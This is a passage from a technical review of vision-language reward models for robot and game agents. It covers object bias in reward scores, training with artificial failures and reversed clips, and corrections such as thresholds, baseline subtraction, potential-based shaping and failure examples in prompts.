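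The scoring rules may even encourage the model to rely on the object. The prompt's example for a score of 1 involves a different object, while instructions for scores of 3 and 4 must keep the original object.

The rules may also explain why RoboReward gives high scores for opening the wrong drawer. For scores of 3 and 4, the prompt forbids switching to another instance of the same object, such as from a cabinet to its upper door. Under the checking prompt, GPT-5 mini must reject an example if the object named in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video. Applied literally, this rule would remove every example of the right action on the wrong object. However, the same prompt lists handling the wrong object as a reason for a score of 1, so GPT-5 mini may have kept some of these examples.

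The rewritten instructions improved accuracy on RoboRewardBench. They accounted for about 60% of the reduction in error that Lee and colleagues got from artificial failures, and videos that stop early accounted for the rest.

Lee and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and trained only the language model and the layers connecting the two. The training can therefore teach the model to use its visual features better, but it can't add new ones. This limit may not matter much for verbs, since LaViLa's frozen video embeddings already contained a good deal of information about actions.

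### Playing the video backwards

Wang and colleagues also kept their video models frozen. They attached a small network, with 0.6% to 1.6% as many parameters as the original model, and trained it on ActionBench's training set. One version used ordinary contrastive training. The other was also trained to reject captions with the opposite verb and to distinguish each clip from its reversed version. To avoid reversing actions that look the same forwards and backwards, they used only clips whose first and second halves differed noticeably.

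The table gives accuracy on SSv2 for both versions of the network. Before this training, most of these scores were close to 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | Antonyms, ordinary training | Antonyms, harder examples | Reversal, ordinary training | Reversal, harder examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 69.8 | 90.7 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| CLIP-ViP | 71.5 | 89.3 | 48.8 | 66.0 |
| Singularity | 63.3 | 82.4 | 51.5 | 68.8 |

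Both versions used the same clips and the same added network, so the harder examples must have caused most of the improvement. InternVideo's results come close to the human scores of 96% and 90%.

The results for the other two models are less convincing. A model that can distinguish a rising book from a falling one should also detect when the clip runs backwards, but CLIP-ViP scored 89.3% on antonyms and only 66.0% on reversal. Some of its improvement on antonyms may come from learning another cue, such as which verbs tend to appear in altered captions. Momeni and colleagues tried to prevent this problem. The training examples also have the same form as the test questions, so the scores may overstate how well the models recognise actions in general.

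The added network specialises in actions, and Wang and colleagues combine its output with the original model's for tasks that also depend on objects. A reward model would need to recognise both actions and objects.

### Rewinding a successful attempt

ReWiND and Robometer reverse video frames to imitate a robot undoing its own progress. Robometer picks three moments in a successful demonstration. The normal clip runs from the first moment to the third. The altered clip either does the same and then runs back to the second moment, or plays the whole segment backwards. The progress targets fall as the frames run back, so the reward should fall when an opened drawer closes again.

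Training on rewound clips prevents the model from reaching a low loss merely by detecting the drawer, because the drawer is in view throughout. However, each frame keeps the progress target from its place in the original video, so a model could get every target right by estimating how far open the drawer is in each frame, without recognising any movement. That is enough for opening a drawer, but not for shaking a bottle, where the start and end look much the same. A rewound clip also never shows the robot using the wrong object.

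Rewinding isn't enough if the underlying model is weak. ReWiND's network is small and doesn't start from a pretrained VLM. Liang and colleagues trained an enlarged version on Robometer's data with the same objectives, but it ranked attempts almost randomly (Kendall's τ of 0.01, compared with 0.64 for Robometer).

A simpler way to use the order of frames is to compare an early frame with a later one. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, tested this with a triplet loss:

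$$L = \max\left(0,\; s(l, \text{early}) - s(l, \text{late}) + \alpha\right)$$

Here s is the similarity between the instruction and a frame. The loss is zero only if the later frame scores higher by at least the margin α. Roy and colleagues compared this loss with the objectives behind several published reward models. For every objective, they used the same image-text model, SigLIP2, and the same 132 Meta-World demonstrations, and tested on three tasks not in the training data. In each test, the model had to choose which of two moments from random or imperfect attempts had the higher true reward.

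The model trained with the triplet loss averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the objective from R3M, an earlier robot model, 52.1% for the objective from LIV, and 46.9% for SigLIP2 without further training. The lead over R3M is small, but the result suggests that some of the apparent advantage of more complex objectives came from better data or larger models. However, the triplet model's scores barely rose during successful demonstrations of opening a door, and none of the other objectives did much better.

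The early and late frames show the same objects, so they make harder negatives than frames from another task. But the triplet loss never pairs a video with a wrong instruction, so it doesn't prevent the score for "close the drawer" from rising while the drawer opens. The tests didn't check for this.

### Letting the reward fall after the action

The triplet loss also assumes that later frames are always closer to the goal. Zhang and colleagues designed AcTOL, their model whose reward rose and fell correctly for opposite actions, to avoid this assumption. For two frames i and j, their objective uses the score

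$$\mathcal{R}_{i,j} = -\left|\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{l}) - \cos(\mathbf{v}_j, \mathbf{l})\right|$$

and trains the model to give frames that are close in time a higher score than frames that are further apart. In other words, similarity to the instruction should change gradually and in order. A second term keeps the image embeddings themselves from jumping between neighbouring frames.

In a kitchen video, AcTOL's reward for "open cupboard" rose until the cupboard was open and then fell as the person moved on to something else. The rewards from R3M and DecisionNCE kept rising. A drop at that point is valuable because a reward that keeps rising would reinforce whatever the agent does next.

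AcTOL's objective doesn't determine whether similarity to the instruction rises or falls during an action. It depends only on how far apart two frames are and on the size of the difference in similarity, so it has the same value when the video runs backwards. A model whose similarity to "open cupboard" fell steadily as the cupboard opened would satisfy it equally well. The direction presumably comes from CLIP, which supplied the starting weights and already associated open cupboards with the word "open". If so, the method may work less well for actions whose end state CLIP doesn't recognise.

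### Putting another object into the same action

Ahn and colleagues change the object in the video and keep the movement. Their method, RCORE, finds the regions of a clip with the most motion and blends in an image from a clip of a different object:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \lambda M)\,x + \lambda M\,x'$$

Here x is a frame of the original clip, x′ is the middle frame of the other clip, M is 1 in the moving regions and 0 elsewhere, and λ controls how strongly x′ shows through. This creates verb-object pairs that are missing from the dataset. For instance, if every drawer in training opens, the method can add a drawer to a clip of something closing. Another part of the loss penalises the model for preferring pairs that were common in training.

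RCORE also trains the verb features to change when the frames are out of order, which C2C's features barely did. With RCORE, fewer errors on new pairs were predictions of pairs from the training set, and accuracy on new pairs improved on both datasets.

The method addresses the cause of the shortcut more directly than random mismatches do, because it breaks the link between the object and its usual verb. But the blended images can look unnatural, and the frame-order penalty could harm training on actions like wiping, where the reversed video shows the same action. Ahn and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that choose from fixed lists of verbs and objects, whereas a reward model would have to judge free-form instructions.

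Clips that show the same action on a different object could also help with the opposite error. Luo and colleagues recommended training examples like these after their drawer experiments, although theirs would have to show two similar objects in the same scene.

### Do the agents improve?

Better recognition is useful here only if it leads to better behaviour. The table shows what each study measured and whether it trained policies both with and without the harder examples.

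| Study | Main evidence | Policies trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Momeni and colleagues | Verb tests | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Antonym and reversal tests | None |
| Ahn and colleagues | New verb-object pairs | None |
| Roy and colleagues | Reward accuracy | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Example reward curves | None; they used the features for imitation |
| Tung and colleagues | Accuracy on spatial relations | Yes, without a comparison |
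| Lee and colleagues | Reward accuracy | Yes, without a comparison |
| Liang and colleagues | Reward accuracy | Yes, with a comparison in simulation |
| *CounterAlign* | Policy success | Yes, with a comparison in simulation |

Tung and colleagues used their detector to train a simulated robot arm to put an orange in a bowl. The policy succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 96% when it learned from the true outcome. With unfamiliar objects, the figures were 50% and 78%. The task used the relation "in", for which the detector's accuracy was already 0.89 before training with hard negatives, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether hard negatives improve policies.

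Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward on a real arm, with 20 trials for each policy.

| Success (%) | Toy monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reward | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B reward | 50 | 80 |
| Human reward | 75 | 90 |

RoboReward was clearly the more useful of the two models. But they differ in size, architecture and training data, so the rewritten instructions may not be the reason. A fairer test would compare RoboReward with the same model trained without the rewritten instructions.

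Liang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison, on two simulated tasks with five runs each. One reward model learned only to predict progress, a second also learned to compare pairs of videos, and a third also learned from failed attempts. Policies learned fastest with the third. They chose tasks that policies could eventually learn almost perfectly from a simple success reward, so the experiment measured learning speed rather than final success. It also didn't record whether the slower policies had trouble with the action, the object or something else.

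*CounterAlign* provides the most detailed comparison, pairing a robot's actions with wrong instructions. Its reward model receives the camera image, the instruction and the robot's motor commands. Because it uses these commands, the model doesn't have to infer the movement from video, but it can't be trained on ordinary videos without recorded commands.

The method selects wrong instructions that are moderately similar to the original, because very similar ones might describe the same behaviour. It also creates examples by replacing both the instruction and the action. Some of these examples may be correct by chance, so training treats them as unlabelled instead of wrong.

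The researchers trained π0.5 further with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data. They then tested the policies on familiar simulated tasks in which either the objects had moved or the task had changed. The figures below are averages of the published results over four groups of tasks.

| Success (%) | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.8 | 24.8 |
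| Offline reinforcement learning, no wrong pairs | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Adding wrong pairs | 38.8 | 31.8 |
| Adding a penalty for overconfident scores | 41.0 | 35.8 |
| Adding unlabelled pairs | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| Full method | 40.8 | 41.0 |

The column for changed tasks is more relevant, because the policy can't succeed on them by repeating what it did in a similar scene. Adding wrong pairs alone made almost no difference. Success rose by about nine points only after the researchers also discouraged overconfident scores and allowed for the possibility that some of the added pairs might be correct. Similarly, Momeni and colleagues had to balance their altered captions before training on them worked properly. Hard examples seem to need careful handling because harder examples are more likely to be mislabeled.

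When only the objects had moved, most of the improvement came before the researchers added any wrong pairs. The full method did better than imitation on all four real-robot tasks, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the wrong pairs from that of reinforcement learning.

### Do artificial failures resemble real ones?

Each way of creating a failure example omits part of what happens in a real failure. An attempt with a rewritten instruction shows a robot competently doing a different task. A rewound clip shows the robot undoing its work, with every object returning along the same path. A video that stops early comes closest to the failed attempt that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 5 out of 5 although the drawer was closed, because it can end with the gripper at the handle and the drawer still shut. But it doesn't show the gripper slipping off and the arm moving away.

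The evidence that harder examples can correct the reward model is mixed. Training on artificial failures improved RoboReward's accuracy mainly on other artificial failures, with no gain on RoboArena. Robometer's results are more encouraging. Training it to compare videos accounted for most of the rise in its Kendall's τ, bringing it to 0.54 without any failed attempts in the data. Those comparisons had to rely largely on mismatched instructions and rewound clips, so what the model learned from them carried over to failed attempts.

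Failures from the intended setting can help much more. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot attempts with many failures and corrections. Its τ on that dataset rose from 0.44 to 0.80, and the average difference between its scores for successes and failures doubled. The same training gave the original Qwen3-VL model a τ of only 0.10, so Robometer's earlier training evidently helped.

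Training on real failures doesn't correct the reward model if the errors that matter are rare among them. Robometer had been trained on many failed attempts, yet it still rewarded opening the wrong drawer when Luo and colleagues tested it. A policy's failures also change as it learns. Here, the policy's training made wrong-drawer errors more common, so failures collected at the start would have under-represented them.

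One solution is to keep adding examples from the policy. Part of the reward in *CounterAlign* comes from a model that learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the current policy's. Training alternates between updating this model and the policy, so the negative examples change along with the policy's behaviour. However, this part of the reward penalises any departure from the demonstrations, even if the robot has found another good way to open a drawer.

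People could instead label whether the action and the object were right in a sample of the policy's attempts, and add the labeled attempts to the training data. The check that Luo and colleagues ran before training already requires similar labels for up to 512 attempts. That many may be enough to correct a reward model for one cabinet, but a model trained on so few scenes could easily learn the position of the right drawer instead of the meaning of "middle".

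## Can the reward be corrected without retraining the model?

The reward can be partly corrected without retraining the model. Most such corrections limit what an agent can gain from a false score but don't make the score more accurate. Two approaches could reduce object bias. One subtracts the score for a description that only names the object, and the other shows a generative model examples of failure. The experiments on both measured overall accuracy or success, so they don't show how much object bias remained. The re-rendered reward also left Robometer unchanged, but it corrected the opposite error and needs a simulator.

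### A threshold and a single payment

Huang and colleagues designed BiMI (binary mutual information) to reduce false positives in encoder-based rewards. It replaces the capped reward given at every step with a calibrated threshold, a one-time reward and a penalty for instructions that trigger the reward too often.

To set the threshold, the researchers score videos that fulfil their instructions and choose the value that at least 90% of the scores exceed. During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time its score reaches the threshold, and the system then moves on to the next instruction. If the reward model gives a score of 0.4 whenever a cow is in view, an agent that looks at the cow receives 1 if the threshold is 0.4 or lower and nothing otherwise, no matter how long it looks.

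The penalty depends on the previous version of the policy. The system counts how often each instruction's score exceeded the threshold in that policy's attempts, and divides by the total for all instructions. It subtracts this share, p(l), from the reward:

$$r(\tau, l) = \max\left(\mathbf{1}\{s(\tau, l) \geq \hat{q}\} - p(l),\; 0\right)$$

Here τ is the agent's recent behaviour, l is the instruction, s is the similarity score and q̂ is the threshold. If 60% of the scores above the threshold were for "climb the ladder", its reward falls to 0.4. An instruction with a 5% share still receives 0.95.

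BiMI limits the damage from object bias but doesn't remove it. The threshold is set using only correct pairs, so it controls how many successes the model misses but not how many failures it accepts. With a threshold set this way, X-CLIP recognised 97% of the correct pairs in Crafter, but most of the pairs it accepted were wrong. The one-time reward also lets a single false positive make the system skip an instruction. The penalty has little effect when false positives are spread evenly across instructions. For example, if ten instructions trigger the reward equally often, each still earns 0.9.

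The table shows how BiMI affected Pixl2R, the reward model that takes only the latest frame as input. DEIR is the exploration reward from the earlier experiments.

| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with threshold and one-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
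| Pixl2R with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with full BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled the score, raising it well above the score with no added reward. In Crafter, the threshold and one-time reward helped slightly, but the penalty more than cancelled the gain. A Crafter agent has to keep drinking water and repeating other actions to survive, and the penalty applies both to instructions that fire often by mistake and to those the agent often carries out.

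BiMI alone made little difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where its rewards are rare. Combined with DEIR, an exploration reward, it raised the score to 0.267. Reward maps show that rewards were then concentrated in important places, with very little given for falling off cliffs. Agents also fetched the first key more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that DEIR helps the agent get from one reliable instruction reward to the next.

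The results look less impressive when compared with DEIR alone. In Minigrid, adding the corrected VLM reward to DEIR raised the score only from 55.5 to 57.7. In Crafter, the combination did worse than no added reward. Results for ELLM-, the other reward model, follow the same pattern, with BiMI and DEIR together scoring 0.279 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, 56.2 in Minigrid and 13.1 in Crafter. BiMI removed much of the harm in Minigrid, but the VLM reward clearly helped exploration only in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

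Zhou and colleagues, who write that BiMI hasn't solved the problem of false positives, set a threshold from the opposite kind of data. Their system, MARVL, records the scores from the agent's first 10,000 steps, when it rarely succeeds, and places the threshold θ at a chosen quantile of them. The reward is then

$$r = \sigma\left(\kappa(\tilde{r} - \theta)\right)$$

where r̃ is the original score, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ controls how steeply it rises. Low scores shrink towards 0 and high ones grow towards 1.

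A threshold based on scores from the early steps directly limits the reward for unskilled behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues removed the threshold, performance collapsed on a button-pressing task. However, the early steps may not include the behaviour that later causes problems. If the gripper rarely reaches the button at first, the threshold won't account for the high scores it might get by hovering there.

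### Subtracting the object

The correction that Rocamonde and colleagues tested, goal-baseline regularisation, uses a second prompt that describes the scene without the goal. Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through **b** and **g**. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\| \alpha \, \mathrm{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\|^2$$

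where proj is the closest point on the line to **s**. With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line matters, and that position depends on

$$\cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{g}) - \cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{b})$$

Subtracting the similarity to a baseline that names the object could in principle remove the reward for merely seeing it, because anything that raises the goal and baseline similarities equally cancels out. Suppose the goal is "hunt a cow" and the baseline is "a cow". If a cow coming into view raises both similarities from 0.20 to 0.30, their difference stays at zero and the agent gets no reward for looking at the cow.

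The cancellation has to be fairly exact, though. If the similarity to "a cow" rises to 0.32 instead, the difference falls to −0.02, and the agent gets more reward by looking away. This could easily happen, because "a cow" describes a picture of a grazing cow better than "hunt a cow" does. A smaller α cancels less. The squared distance between the image and the line is then weighted by (1 − α)², which is a quarter at α = 0.5, so the cow's presence can still affect the reward.

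Subtracting the object also doesn't help the model recognise hunting. If CLIP gives similar embeddings to a picture of someone attacking a cow and one of someone standing beside it, the subtraction leaves mostly noise. It could even worsen the opposite error, which is rewarding the right action on the wrong object. With "the middle drawer" as the baseline for "open the middle drawer", the subtraction would remove much of what identifies the drawer and leave mainly the act of opening.

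Rocamonde and colleagues' baselines already named the object: "a humanoid robot", "pole and cart" and "a car in the mountain". But each object was the subject of every picture in its task, so these experiments couldn't show whether the baseline cancels the effect of an object's presence on the reward. The correction did sometimes help in other ways. In the car task, with realistic textures, a larger α made the reward rise more smoothly towards the top of the hill. For kneeling, the correction brought CLIP's scores closer to human labels, especially with smaller models.

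The correction didn't help with the three poses that the humanoid had not learned well from CLIP's rewards. An α of 0.2 made no clear difference, and 0.4 and 0.6 made the results worse. For crossed arms and hands on hips, this would be expected if CLIP's embeddings contain too little information about the pose.

MARVL projects its embeddings in a similar way, with "robot arm" as the baseline and instructions such as "robot press button" as goals. Because the baseline includes the robot but not the button, the direction from baseline to goal represents both the button and the pressing. Using "robot arm and button" as the baseline might reduce object bias more.

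MARVL's treatment of images looks more promising. It draws a line from the embedding of the starting image to that of a goal image, and reduces the components of the current image's embedding that don't lie along this line. An untouched button appears in both the starting and goal images, so its presence should contribute little. The method could also help with the opposite error, since an image of the middle drawer open differs from one of the upper drawer open, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

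The drawback is that someone has to provide goal images. Zhou and colleagues collected theirs by hand, and also tried having a language model divide up the task and an image model generate the images. Agents learned even faster with the generated images, though their progress was less steady.

### Paying for changes in the score

Potential-based shaping stops an agent from profiting by collecting the same false score again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add a certain kind of reward without changing which policy is best. The method treats the score as a potential Φ and pays for changes in it:

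$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here r is the true task reward, and s and s′ are the states before and after the action.

Suppose again that the score is 0.4 with a cow in view and 0 otherwise, and that γ is 0.99. Bringing the cow into view gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and each further step of looking gives 0.396 − 0.4 = −0.004. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this per-step penalty, (1 − γ)Φ. If the agent looks forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.396 and exactly cancel the first reward, whereas the direct reward gave a discounted total of 40 for the same behavior.

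The same cancellation happens for any behaviour. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials drop out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) notes that the final potential must be zero even when a time limit ends the episode. Otherwise, an agent could gain reward by having the cow in view at the end.

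Shaping also needs a true task reward r, because the equation implies that without it every policy would earn the same total and the agent would have nothing to learn. A robot that has only camera images often lacks such a reward. If a VLM is used to detect task success, its false positives become part of r, and shaping does not correct them.

How heavily later rewards are discounted also matters. Zhao and colleagues use a general pretrained model to estimate how far an agent has got through a list of milestones, and take that estimate as the potential. They then discount later rewards more heavily than γ does. With an effective discount of 0.5, the later penalties for looking at the cow forever would cancel only 0.004 of the initial 0.396, so the agent would again gain from a false score. Zhao and colleagues' agents still succeeded more often at text-based household and science tasks than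 agents rewarded only for the outcome.

### What shaping doesn't fix

Shaping does not correct the score, and a false score still guides exploration. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potential added to its estimate of each action's value. A score of 0.4 for seeing a cow therefore acts like a mistaken first guess. The agent will tend to look for cows until experience corrects the guess, which may not happen before training ends. Similarly, a policy shaped with Robometer's scores would still earn an immediate reward for opening the wrong drawer.

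Shaping can also penalise real progress. With γ = 0.99, a rise in the score from 0.400 to 0.403 gives a reward of about −0.001. Rewarding changes in MineCLIP's score had already failed on Fan and colleagues' cow hunt. If the score stays flat until the cow is dead, rewarding changes does not help the agent hunt.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) compares shaping with direct use of the same kind of score. Its method asks a small VLM which of two images is closer to the goal, then trains a separate network on the answers, leaving the VLM unchanged. That network's output serves as the potential. The comparison method, RL-VLM-F, adds the network's output directly to the reward. Agents in both groups also received the true reward.

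On five simulated robot tasks, learning was always faster with shaping than with the true reward alone. Direct use did about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. The VLM's accuracy doesn't explain which tasks suffered, so the kind of mistakes a model makes evidently matters as well as the number. Direct use helped with opening a window, where only 55% of the VLM's answers were right, but interfered with learning to turn on a stove burner, where 70% were right.

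On two further tasks, the VLM's answers were right 48% of the time for opening a drawer and 49% for opening a door. Always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. Both images show the drawer or door, so the VLM can't choose by checking which one contains it. Shaping with these nearly useless answers still did slightly better than the true reward alone, whereas using them directly could do worse.

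Müller and Kudenko also replaced the VLM on the door task with simulated answers of known accuracy. Agents learned faster when accuracy was about 60% or higher. When every answer was wrong, they learned slowly at first but still learned the task. This is good evidence that shaping limits the damage from wrong answers, but agents on the door task sometimes open the door by chance. If a task requires a long chase or a precise grasp, a misled agent may never receive the true reward that would correct it.

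Newer methods derive the potential from different sources. *Reward-Zero* (2026) computes it by comparing a caption of the current scene with a description of the goal. If the caption mentions the drawer but not whether it is open, the potential will have the same object bias as before.

### Stages and consecutive frames

MARVL also divides each task into stages with their own instructions and goal images. The agent moves to the next stage when the current image is similar enough to the goal image. This gives the agent guidance between first seeing an object and completing the task. On eight Meta-World tasks, agents trained with MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with earlier VLM rewards. On some tasks, they matched agents trained with a handwritten reward.

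However, some of this improvement does require retraining. Because CLIP's embeddings of Meta-World images clustered by camera view rather than by task, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 500 images from several views. They trained it to separate scene content from camera view by combining the scene from one image with the view from another and reconstructing the result. Afterwards, the embeddings clustered by task.

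Removing the stages or the projection slowed learning but didn't lower final success. Removing the fine-tuning consistently made performance worse, and severely so on a different simulated robot. This makes sense because a threshold chosen for one camera view can be wrong for another if moving the camera changes the score more than pressing the button does.

*CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) scores the movement itself. Its model receives the images from just before and just after an action and chooses the best match from a list of descriptions. For opening a drawer, the descriptions and their rewards are reaching the handle (1/4), hooking it (2/4), pulling the drawer (3/4), and the drawer being open (1). Any movement that fits none of them gets no reward, so an agent that waits beside a closed drawer should get none.

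This comes closer to removing object bias than a threshold or shaping does. The drawer is in both images whether the gripper reaches for it or pulls it, so its presence can't determine which description fits. But the method requires retraining. Dang and Edelkamp fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 labelled image pairs per task. Many of the pairs came from untrained and partly trained policies, so that CLIP would learn to recognise unwanted movements. They also wrote the list of movements for each task by hand.

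In six Meta-World tasks, Dang and Edelkamp's image-based reward did better overall than both the benchmark's own reward and a CLIP model fine-tuned to recognise the goal state. A version that read object positions from the simulator did better still, by a large margin on some tasks. Since both versions use the same list of movements, Dang and Edelkamp attribute the gap to the image model's mistakes.

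### Showing the model examples of failure

A generative reward model can take examples in its prompt, so its judgement can change without any training. Tian and colleagues tried this with GVL, which prompts GPT-5, and again compared its rankings with those of human evaluators. They gave it three kinds of failure example from the same tasks:

- Text alone, in which a language model summarised what evaluators had criticised, such as grasping the right object but failing to release it.
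- The same text with images from real failed attempts.
- Text, images and a score for each moment of the failed attempt.

The attempts had no moment-by-moment labels, so the researchers used GVL itself to generate the scores for the last kind of example. They had it score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

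Text alone helped little. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, where failures are easy to see. On the hardest tasks, pouring and using tools, videos weren't enough, but examples with scores improved accuracy by about 10%. In one attempt, the robot dropped a wiper partway through, and GVL lowered the attempt's score sharply only when given an example with scores.

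The weak effect of text is a little surprising, because a hint about false premises helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a good deal on CFG-Bench. But Tian and colleagues' text described physical mistakes, which the model then had to recognise in a video.

Failure examples could reduce object bias, since a low-scored video of a gripper slipping off the right handle shows that the handle's presence isn't enough. A low-scored video of the wrong drawer opening could equally well address the opposite error. The simple tasks where videos helped included both missed grasps and wrong objects, but Tian and colleagues didn't report the two separately. No model had exceeded 0.62 on tool use before the videos were added, so even a gain of ten percentage points would leave over a quarter of the comparisons wrong.
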